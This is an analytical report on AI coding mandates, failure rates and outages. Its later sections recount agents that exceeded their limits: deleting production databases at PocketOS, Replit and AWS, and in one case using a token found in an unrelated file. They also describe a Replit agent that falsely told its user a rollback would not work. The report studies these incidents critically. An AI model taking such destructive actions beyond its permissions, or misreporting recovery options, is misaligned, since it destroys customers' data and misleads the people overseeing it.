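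The strongest argument for mandates is that some gains require a whole team to change. An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that using AI throughout development had brought larger gains than using it selectively. This fits Amazon's earlier finding that code spent most of its time waiting, a delay that no individual can fix by choosing a better tool.

Tools can also spread without a mandate. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents in early 2026 and found that use spread largely through colleagues and managers who already used them. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests. At the company that ordered a doubling, output barely changed when the order came, but rose as individual engineers started using the tools. The order probably still mattered, because many engineers started using Claude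 Code in the wave of adoption that followed it.

Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, argues that mandates may raise productivity at first but that employees later feel devalued and look for ways to comply only superficially. He made this argument to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) found strain among staff even at a firm that encouraged its projects to experiment with AI without requiring it. None of these sources compares outages under mandated and voluntary use.

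Simple usage targets have also become less useful as adoption has grown. DX's podcast *AI in engineering*, which draws on data from a company that measures engineering teams, put adoption among developers at 95% by mid-2026, so a target of 80% would do little.

### From mandate to outage

Mandates can lead to outages most directly by increasing the number of changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests more than tripled, and each developer's output about doubled. Most of Amazon's retail teams had orders to release three times as fast, which would triple their failures if the failure rate per release stayed the same. The rise in changes is well measured, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from mandates and how much from tools that engineers would have used anyway.

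Changes have also become larger, which makes them harder to review and reverse. The median pull request at the same company grew from 35 lines to 61, and DX reports that the average in its data rose from 42 to 72. One reason, according to Justin Reock of DX, is that models tend to write wordy code. Another is that an engineer facing a 45-minute build may put five features into one pull request to wait only once. Mandates may have little to do with the growth. Brian Houck, also of DX, points out that the easy way to inflate a count of pull requests is to split them up, which is good practice. A target for the number of pull requests should make them smaller, if it has any effect.

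There is good evidence that reviewers have less time for each change. He and colleagues found that pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Managers can make this worse by assuming AI has already saved the time. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software workers, said bosses were "giving me more work to do in less time". *From Gains to Strains* (2025), a study of burnout among developers, found that junior staff with tight deadlines tend to paste in AI output without thinking it through. It is less certain that hurried review lets more faults through, because reversals of merged changes stayed flat at He and colleagues' company.

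Adoption mandates could plausibly lead engineers to give agents wide permissions, but this is unproven. Approving every command takes up some of the time an agent is supposed to save, so an engineer under pressure has a reason to approve everything in advance. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Amazon blamed a disruption in December 2025 on an engineer with "broader permissions than expected", and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Neither account shows that the 80% target affected the permissions engineers set. A company can encourage AI use and still control access. The firm in the *Psychological Costs* study had rules about giving agents passwords and other credentials.

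Most usage measures ignore failures. If an agent writes a faulty change and then spends hours repairing it, both the change and the repair add to the token count. After Amazon closed KiroRank, it began to track "normalized deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as AI-assisted code that ships. That is a better measure than tokens, but by that description it would still count a deployment that breaks something an hour later. Conaway argues that developers who are rewarded for volume may become more willing to accept poor code without a rigorous review. This concern is reasonable, but Conaway's article has no measurements to support it.

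A mandate could also make people reluctant to report that a tool caused harm. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees lie about how much AI has helped them. Someone who has told a manager that an agent saves hours every week has a reason to leave the agent out of an incident report. One worker in the Huxiu article deliberately left AI's mistakes uncorrected, for fear that the system would learn the job and replace them. These are accounts of everyday work, and nobody has counted incidents that went unreported for this reason. Amazon's engineers did write an internal postmortem of the December disruption, which is some evidence against such reluctance, but the employees who discussed it with the Financial Times did so anonymously.

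### Targets for quality

None of these mandates, as their companies or the press described them, set a limit on failures. The metrics in Amazon's retail document included weekly deployments per engineer, monthly users, a satisfaction score and how often engineers used AI output. The company that ordered a doubling measured merged pull requests, and the Chinese company counted queries. Amazon's October guideline comes closest to a quality target. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the guideline emphasises results for customers over the amount of AI an engineer uses, but this aim is much broader than a limit on failures.

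Shopify has replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added "circuit breakers" that catch runaway agents and flag sudden jumps in daily spending. These changes protect its systems and budget, but they do not measure code quality. Starburst, a data company, ignores token counts and judges its use of AI by DORA's standard measures and by how long it takes to resolve incidents. Conaway recommends this approach and suggests also measuring how often teams have to rework their code.

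An employer that orders faster releases could also limit the change failure rate, but if the rate only held steady, the number of failures would still rise with the number of deployments. A team that triples its deployments would have to cut its rate by two-thirds, for example from 5% to about 1.7%, to keep the number of failures the same.

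## Failure rates as AI writes more of the changes

Even if a team keeps its number of failures the same as it releases more, the harm stays level only if each failure is also no worse than before. The expected damage is the product of three numbers:

*expected damage = number of changes × change failure rate × mean damage per failure*

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them fail, which gives 50 failures. If AI tools help it make 2,000 changes and the failure rate rises to 6%, it will have 120 failures, or 2.4 times as many. Most of the increase comes from volume, because 2,000 changes at the old rate would give 100 failures. To get back to 50, the company would have to cut the rate to 2.5%, half of what it was before AI. It could also accept 120 failures and keep total damage the same by cutting the mean damage per failure by 58%, for example by reversing bad changes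 sooner. Damage here can mean hours of downtime, lost revenue or anything else the company can add up.

The mean can hide how unevenly downtime is spread across failures. If 49 of the 50 failures last ten minutes and one lasts eight hours, the long one accounts for about half of the downtime. Halving the number of short failures would then reduce total downtime by only about a quarter.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a change. Most studies count pull requests, but a single deployment can contain dozens of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised software releases. If a company puts twice as much code into the same weekly release, the number of deployments stays the same, but each one is more likely to fail.

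### Google's surveys of software teams

DORA asks professionals how much they use AI and how well their teams' deployments go, then estimates how the answers are related. In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a drop of about 1.5% in throughput (how many changes a team delivers, and how fast) and about 7.2% in stability. The stability figure comes from survey answers, so it does not mean that 7.2% more deployments failed.

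*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. Higher AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability tends to come second.

The 2025 effect on instability was the second largest that DORA estimated, after the effect on how effective individuals felt. It was still modest, at most 0.2 standard deviations on the chart in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which statisticians usually call small. The effect is also measured in standard deviations on a survey scale, so it cannot be converted directly into a failure rate.

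DORA's design is weaker than its sample size suggests. According to a passage quoted by RedMonk (2025), DORA compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, and estimates that the one who uses more AI will report more instability. The comparison is made at one moment, and nobody assigned people to use AI. A team with an unreliable system may turn to AI because it has so much to repair, or an ambitious manager may push for both AI and risky releases. The same person also reports both the AI use and the failures, so someone who blames AI for a bad month may overstate both.

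DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating financial returns, includes a sample calculation for an imaginary company with 500 technical staff. In it, DORA assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. DORA did not measure this rise, and InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) correctly describes the higher rate as assumed.

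DORA applies the damage formula to a hypothetical company. Without AI, the company deploys 50 times a year, 5% of deployments fail, and each failure takes four hours to fix at $100,000 an hour, for a yearly cost of $1 million. With AI, it deploys 56 times and 6% fail, which raises the cost to $1.344 million. About $120,000 of the extra $344,000 comes from the additional deployments, and the rest from the higher failure rate. DORA assumes that repairs still take four hours.

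In this example the extra failures barely matter, because DORA credits AI with about $12 million a year in saved time and new features. But that depends on the company deploying only once a week. If it deployed 50 times a week and the other assumptions stayed the same, the extra failures would cost $17.9 million, more than the benefits. Few companies that deploy so often would lose $400,000 from each failure, so they would need to know their own cost per failure before using the calculator. DORA calls the results a "high-uncertainty estimate" and asks companies to put in their own figures.

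DORA infers from AI's larger estimated effect on effectiveness that developers gain more time from it than they lose to instability. But the two effects are measured in standard deviations of different scales, not in hours, so comparing their sizes doesn't show a net gain in time. DORA also treats the instability as a temporary effect of learning to use AI. The association between AI use and instability has now appeared in two surveys a year apart, and DORA acknowledges that nobody can predict how long the learning period will last.

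### A company where pull requests doubled

He and colleagues studied records, rather than survey answers, from the company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

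The researchers looked for a fall in quality by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, which is encouraging because a large increase in bad code should raise that share.

The number of reverts still grew, because pull requests increased faster than the share reverted fell. The researchers estimate that pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold and reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold. In the damage formula, the failure rate fell by about a fifth, but the number of failures per developer grew by 40%.

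The study also has the best evidence on whether AI itself changed the revert rate. The researchers compared each developer's revert rate before and after they started using AI, and compared that change with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. After adoption, the share of a developer's pull requests that were reverted fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is too small a change to distinguish confidently from zero. This method cannot detect the effect of anything that reached all developers at once, such as the automated reviews that the company gave most pull requests from mid-2025, whether or not AI had written them. Those reviews may have caught faults that would otherwise have led to reverts.

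The paper also reports that pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. This doesn't show that AI's own changes had to be undone less often. Developers can usually create a revert with one click, so they have little reason to ask an agent for one.

More worryingly, pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, faster than new features (2.1 times) or pull requests overall (1.8 times). The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. They found that after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. That check misses faults that somebody else fixed and any that took longer than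 two weeks to appear.

The extra work was also mostly in newer code. Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This company's oldest code is a large core program begun in 2012. If the company's most important functions still run there, the extra changes were mostly in code where a failure does less damage, and a company that uses agents to change its core code might not see its revert rate stay steady.

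### Reverts and outages

Reverts are a poor measure of outages. A data update unrelated to any pull request triggered Google's June 2025 outage, and engineers stopped the damage by switching off the faulty code path. Engineers who turn off a feature flag or write a quick repair also leave no revert behind. Developers also revert changes that never hurt anyone, because a test broke or a manager changed their mind.

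Reverts also lag behind the changes they undo. When output climbs every month, some of April's reverts undo changes from February and March, but the researchers divide all of them by April's larger total. This understates the share of changes that get reverted. The effect is small when most reverts happen within days, and larger for defects that take weeks to surface.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the long-term cost of maintaining code, and claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The study supports that conclusion, making it unlikely that code quality collapses when AI writes most of a company's code, but it does not show whether rare, large outages became more or less common.

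### The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request

Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering data, reported in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI use. It concluded that each merged pull request had become more than three times as likely to cause an incident.

Some writers credit this number to DORA. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), for example, lists it among the findings of DORA's 2026 report, along with a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both numbers come from Faros, and neither is in DORA's report. The confusion may have started with a Faros post, *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which presents Faros' own measurements beside DORA's.

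Faros used about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it calculated the percentage change in each measure between the two quarters with the lowest AI use and the two with the highest. It published only measures that had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use. Six companies is very few for a claim about the whole industry, and leaving out measures with no clear relationship to AI use makes the overall pattern look more consistent than it was.

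There is also no comparison group. A team's quarter of lowest AI use nearly always comes before its quarter of highest use. Anything else that changed in between, such as more customers, a reorganisation or a new monitoring system that logs previously unrecorded faults, therefore counts as an effect of AI.

The figures are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%, which would put the rise in incidents per pull request at about 36%, not the reported 242.7%. For the reported figure to fit the rise in monthly incidents, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half.

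One possible explanation is how Faros combined its teams' figures, which it does not describe. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests both before and after adopting AI. Incidents rise from 1 to 8 on the first team, up 700%, and fall from 10 to 9 on the second, down 10%. The average of the two changes is a 345% rise, but total incidents rose only 55%, from 11 to 17. Teams that start with almost no incidents can dominate an average like this. The measures may also come from different sets of companies. Either way, the 242.7% should not be used as the change in failure rate in the damage formula.

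The pull requests also grew by 51.3% in size, and Faros has not yet adjusted its incident figures for this. If the true rise in incidents per pull request was nearer 36%, a line of merged code was no more likely to cause an incident than before, and the increase came from larger pull requests. In the tenth or so of the data that covers deployments, teams deployed about 11% less often even though developers merged more.

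Newer Faros data look quite different. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), published in August and updated in September, covers the most recent 12 months and again includes 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams.

| Change as AI use rose | April 2026 report | August 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
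| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |

The 125.4% rise in monthly incidents and the 14.5% rise in incidents per pull request are consistent if the number of pull requests roughly doubled. Much as in the example at the start of this section, the extra pull requests would then account for most of the added incidents, and the higher failure rate would account for only a few. Teams also took 25.8% longer to fix each incident, so the total time spent fixing incidents rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level, if both averages describe the same teams.

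Faros interprets the smaller rise in incidents per pull request as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. It may have, but the two studies use different baselines. The April report compared teams with a time when many of them barely used AI. The later data start within the past year, when most teams were already using it, so the 14.5% rise may come on top of any earlier increase. It doesn't show that incidents per change have returned to their earlier level.

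Faros and DORA also disagree about who is at risk. DORA argues that AI amplifies what a team already does well or badly, so good testing and a good internal platform offer some protection. Faros found the same decline among companies with strong engineering practices, and argues that DORA missed it because surveys record how developers feel. That criticism goes too far, since DORA's respondents did report more instability. A company with good monitoring may also record incidents that a careless one never notices, which would make the two look more alike in Faros's data than they are. Without a comparison group, neither dataset can show whether good practices are enough.

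Faros and DORA mostly describe people working with AI assistants. In the April data, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and deployments, has also reported, based on about 28 million runs, strain as AI code reaches those stages. But a failed build stops a change before it reaches users, so more failed builds need not mean more outages.

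### What engineering leaders report

The figures most often seen in headlines come from surveys by companies that sell tools for finding or preventing faults. Undo, which makes debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% of them said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

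Other vendors' surveys had similar results. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and leaders, in which 89% reported at least one AI-related production incident and one in four said AI-generated code had directly caused a complete outage. Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* describes a survey of more than 200 technology leaders, in which 81% reported production failures tied to AI-generated code. The two 81% figures match by coincidence, since they come from different people answering different questions.

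These surveys show that AI-linked incidents are common, but not that AI code fails more often than human code. Almost any large company would report "at least one" incident. If incidents happen at random and at the same average rate across companies, an average of only about 1.7 per company in six months means that 81% of companies will have at least one. A company that merges thousands of AI-written changes in that time could have that many incidents even if far fewer than 1% of the changes failed.

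If AI-written code is exactly as reliable as human-written code, a company where AI writes 90% of changes will find AI-written code in about 90% of its change-induced incidents. A survey can therefore measure the risk of AI-written changes only if it also counts incidents caused by human-written changes and the total number of changes of each kind. The vendors' published figures do not include this comparison.

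Technology leaders' accounts may also be unreliable. Faros reports that in a survey of 200 technology leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at review, while 78% said production incidents had increased. Both could be true, since code can look good to a reviewer and still fail under real traffic, or the number of changes may have grown faster than their quality. Leaders who hear about outages second-hand may also blame AI because it is the most obvious change.

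### Why there is no clean experiment

A better study would randomly choose some changes for AI to write and then count the outages that followed. Such studies are getting harder to run. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers. O'Reilly reports that the most enthusiastic developers would no longer work without AI, and METR concluded that controlled measurement had become nearly impossible. At the company He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last major model release in the data, and they probably differed from their colleagues in other ways.

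Outages are also too rare for a small trial to show whether AI makes them more frequent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers would need about 8,000 changes with AI and 8,000 without. If one change in 10,000 starts a serious outage and AI raises that risk by a fifth as well, they would need more than 4 million changes in each group, several times as many as the FCA collected from British financial firms. This is why studies use reverts and bug counts instead, and why a single company will probably never learn from its own records whether AI has made its worst outages more frequent.

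Researchers have studied the quality of the code itself. In earlier research on open-source projects, He and colleagues found that the AI coding tool Cursor brought a short-term gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later had to modify AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain. Both findings bear on outages only indirectly, since complex code can run for years without failing and a simple wrong setting can stop a service in seconds.

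A more practical approach would be to introduce a safeguard in stages, rather than AI itself. A large company could give its agents a new testing requirement one department at a time, in random order, and compare incidents between departments that have it and those still waiting. Managers would learn whether the safeguard works, though not the total effect of AI. He and colleagues recommend staggered rollouts across several companies to separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing experience.

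The number of failures has probably risen wherever AI has greatly increased the number of changes. It is much less clear that each change has become riskier. Reverts at one well-run company suggest that it hasn't, Faros's newer data suggest that it has slightly, and DORA's respondents say their deployments have become less stable. A company planning its on-call staffing would do well to assume that its failure rate will stay about the same, so that failures grow with the number of changes, and to check that assumption against its own incidents every few months.

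It would also need to count the changes that agents operating live systems make without a pull request. Otherwise an agent's mistake adds an incident but no pull request, which raises the number of incidents per pull request, and an analyst who looks only at that ratio will blame the code.

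## Agents that change production systems directly

Several companies and customers have described failures that began when an agent changed a live system without a pull request. Their accounts are detailed enough to show how the failures happened, but the people involved often disagree about who or what was at fault.

### How an operating agent works

An operating agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. A person gives it a goal in plain language, such as finding out why a login fails. The program sends the model the goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, which may include a command line, a database and a cloud provider's API (the interface through which other programs send the provider instructions). The model replies with a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to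 produce its next request. The loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or the program reaches a limit.

The program needs credentials to do any of this, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that works like a key). It usually uses those of the person who started it. The system receiving the request checks that the credentials are valid but cannot check whether the request makes sense. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for the hosting company Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled an agent's command to delete a database just as it would have handled one from a deployment pipeline.

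The program can pause before each command and ask a person for approval. If the user has approved all commands in advance, each step may take only seconds, and the agent may finish before anyone reads what it is doing.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, later gave its own version, so this is the best documented of the cases.

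The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds with one API call.

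On Saturday morning, renters arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway eventually recovered all the data. It keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site, but deleting the volume had also made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Users who deleted a volume through the control panel had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

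Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token made the broadest type the easiest to choose. The narrower tokens he lists limit access to one workspace, project or environment. Apart from a login system for outside apps, he mentions no way to limit access to one kind of action, such as editing web addresses, so Crane's complaint seems partly right.

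Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he answered, according to Information Age. That distinction offers little protection when an agent can search files, because it can use any key it can read.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model writes every answer from the conversation so far, and an angry question invites an apology. The answer also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, the system that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. That rule does not mention deleting storage.

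### Replit, July 2025

An earlier case involved Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an AI agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the software investor Jason Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for browsing a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that it had erased the database. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified reports that the agent erased records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

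The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. He also asked the agent for an explanation, and one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. An engineer who believed the agent about the rollback might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin's freeze had been an instruction in a chat, which the platform did not enforce.

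### Amazon's cost service, December 2025

In mid-December 2025 an AWS service that customers use to study their spending failed in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that a second person normally approves such changes at Amazon, but that the engineers had not asked for approval.

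Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, saying that the disruption was brief, affected AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. It did not say how long the disruption lasted. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

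The two accounts are compatible, since Amazon's is about why the deletion was possible and the employees' is about why it happened. The agent's command would have failed if its role had fewer permissions, so the role was part of the cause. But an engineer with the same role who wanted to fix a small problem would probably have hesitated before deleting an environment that customers were using. Even if the same error could happen with any tool, it might happen more often with some than with others.

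Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had set the tool not to ask. Amazon did not explain which. The incident shows that approval prompts can fail if an engineer approved the deletion without reading it, but not if someone had switched the prompts off.

The accounts conflict more directly over a second, earlier event. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool, had been at the centre of that outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that the event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its rebuttal that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only an internal system. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

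After the December event, Amazon introduced staff training and required peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers agents' access as well as people's. No source connects Amazon's 80% target for AI use to the engineers' decision to let Kiro act.

### Amazon's store, March 2026

Amazon's retail website and app went down for nearly six hours in early March 2026. Customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported trouble to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed a software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months that had wide impact, and listed "Gen-AI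 assisted changes" among their features. It also said that Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI.

According to the newspaper, the senior vice-president Dave Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code, that reports of new approval requirements were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

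The two sides disagree partly because they had different periods in mind. Amazon's reply covers a few outages within one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trend in the document went back to the third quarter of 2025, so the reply does not rule out AI-assisted changes in the months before. Roytburg also relays the newspaper's finding that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether that person was correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

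The status of the sign-off rule is also unclear. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the store. Amazon may have added this friction without requiring extra approvals, or the note may have proposed a rule that never took effect. Job cuts are another possible explanation for the outages. Engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes.

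Amazon said that no agent changed anything in the store and that an engineer acted on bad advice using their own credentials. If there was no AI-written code to review, code review could not have caught the error. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

### What the failures have in common

The table compares the three cases in which an agent reportedly acted on production itself.

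| | PocketOS | Replit | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access wider than the task needed | Yes, an account-wide token | Yes, a development agent could reach production | Yes, by Amazon's own account |
| Deletion as a repair | Yes | Unclear | Reported, but not confirmed by Amazon |
| Wrong idea of the target | Apparently took production storage for staging | Possibly, after empty query results | Unknown |
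| Approval outside the agent | None | None, despite the freeze | No second approver, according to employees |
| Recovery | Full, but backups first looked lost | Possible, though the agent denied it | After 13 hours, reportedly |

Agents may resort to deletion because in many settings it is a sensible repair. Engineers often rebuild a broken test environment from scratch, since this is quicker than finding the fault and nothing of value is lost. The same deletion in production destroys customers' data, and Abdelwahab writes that agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging. He adds that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, where a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, and Crane has an interest in blaming his suppliers, but the sequence of events at PocketOS supports both accounts.

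Written instructions did not prevent the damage at PocketOS or Replit. Crane's project had safety rules and Lemkin had declared a freeze, but both relied on the model that issued the command to follow them. A check in the API or the database would have blocked the command regardless of the model's output. For example, a token restricted to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

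The backups were weak partly because users lacked information about them. At both companies the data still existed, but people believed for a time that it was gone. Railway's customers could not see the off-site copies, and Replit's user had no information except what the agent said.

More recent reports describe similar losses, with less detail. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site, the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season. Neither case yet has the matching accounts from customer and supplier that make the PocketOS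 case so informative.

### How common such failures are

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. According to AI Eng Simplified, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, logged 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. That category is much broader than damage to production.

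Neither the two counts nor the vendors' surveys of engineering leaders give a rate, because nobody has counted the agent actions that caused no trouble. The number of harmful cases is uncertain too. Companies have little reason to publish their own incidents, and the December event at AWS became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper. On the other hand, stories about runaway agents spread more widely than stories about engineers who typed the wrong command.

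The shared features in the table have the same limitation. Access wider than the task requires may be just as common at companies whose agents have never deleted anything, and no one has measured whether companies with narrow permissions have fewer failures. The reason to think excess access matters is that the steps of each failure are known, and at PocketOS at least, removing that access would have stopped the deletion.

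The cases also can't show that agents are more dangerous than people or ordinary automation. In *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, The Register reported a spokesperson's statement that the company had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but noted the absence of supporting data. The AWS outage of October 2025, which began with conventional automation, lasted about 15 hours and affected far more customers than any of the agent failures described here. So far, the known damage from agents that operate systems has mostly fallen on small companies and minor services. That may be because agents are fairly safe, or because large companies have not yet given them access to their most important systems.

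### Agents as first responders

Incident response gives companies their strongest reason to let agents operate production, because a faulty change can do damage at 2 a.m. while the on-call engineer is asleep. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should take the first shift, and he sells a product that does this.

Boris Tane argues that AI agents could help companies catch faults earlier. Companies set their alarms to ignore small problems, such as a response time that has risen by 3%, because every alarm may wake an engineer. An agent can investigate each alarm without taking up an engineer's time, so a company could set many more of them. Tane also thinks coding agents have made engineers' attention scarcer, because teams can now write software faster than people can work out what broke. His agent would close false alarms with an explanation, trace real faults to their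 cause and propose fixes as pull requests. It would wake an engineer only when it could not solve the problem, and would hand over the evidence it had collected.

Some evidence supports the diagnostic half of this. Amazon's Kiro team runs its own agent on incidents in the service that answers Kiro users' requests. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call only had to choose what to do about it. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a median of 14 minutes to a first analysis of failures in the company's internal system for building and testing code. Both companies sell the agents they describe, and neither published how often the first diagnosis was wrong.

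Both teams also limit what the agent may do. Somarouthu's agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. This is the same tool that reportedly deleted an environment in December. At Anthropic, people review and merge the on-call agent's proposed fixes. An engineer there has given a separate agent his own permissions so that it can turn new features up or down behind feature flags, which is easy to reverse.

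Read-only access doesn't remove every risk, as the outdated wiki at Amazon's store showed. Somarouthu's system saves engineers' corrections and supplies them to every later session. At one point, the part that captures these corrections accepted whatever text was pending. A false correction saved that way could mislead many investigations before anyone noticed.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the rare one that they can't. Tane assumes that an agent in difficulty will call a person, whereas Hochstein fears that it will first try several repairs and make the problem worse. The engineers who then join would face a fault that was too hard for the agents, in a system that the agents have altered, and might have to work against agents that are still making changes.

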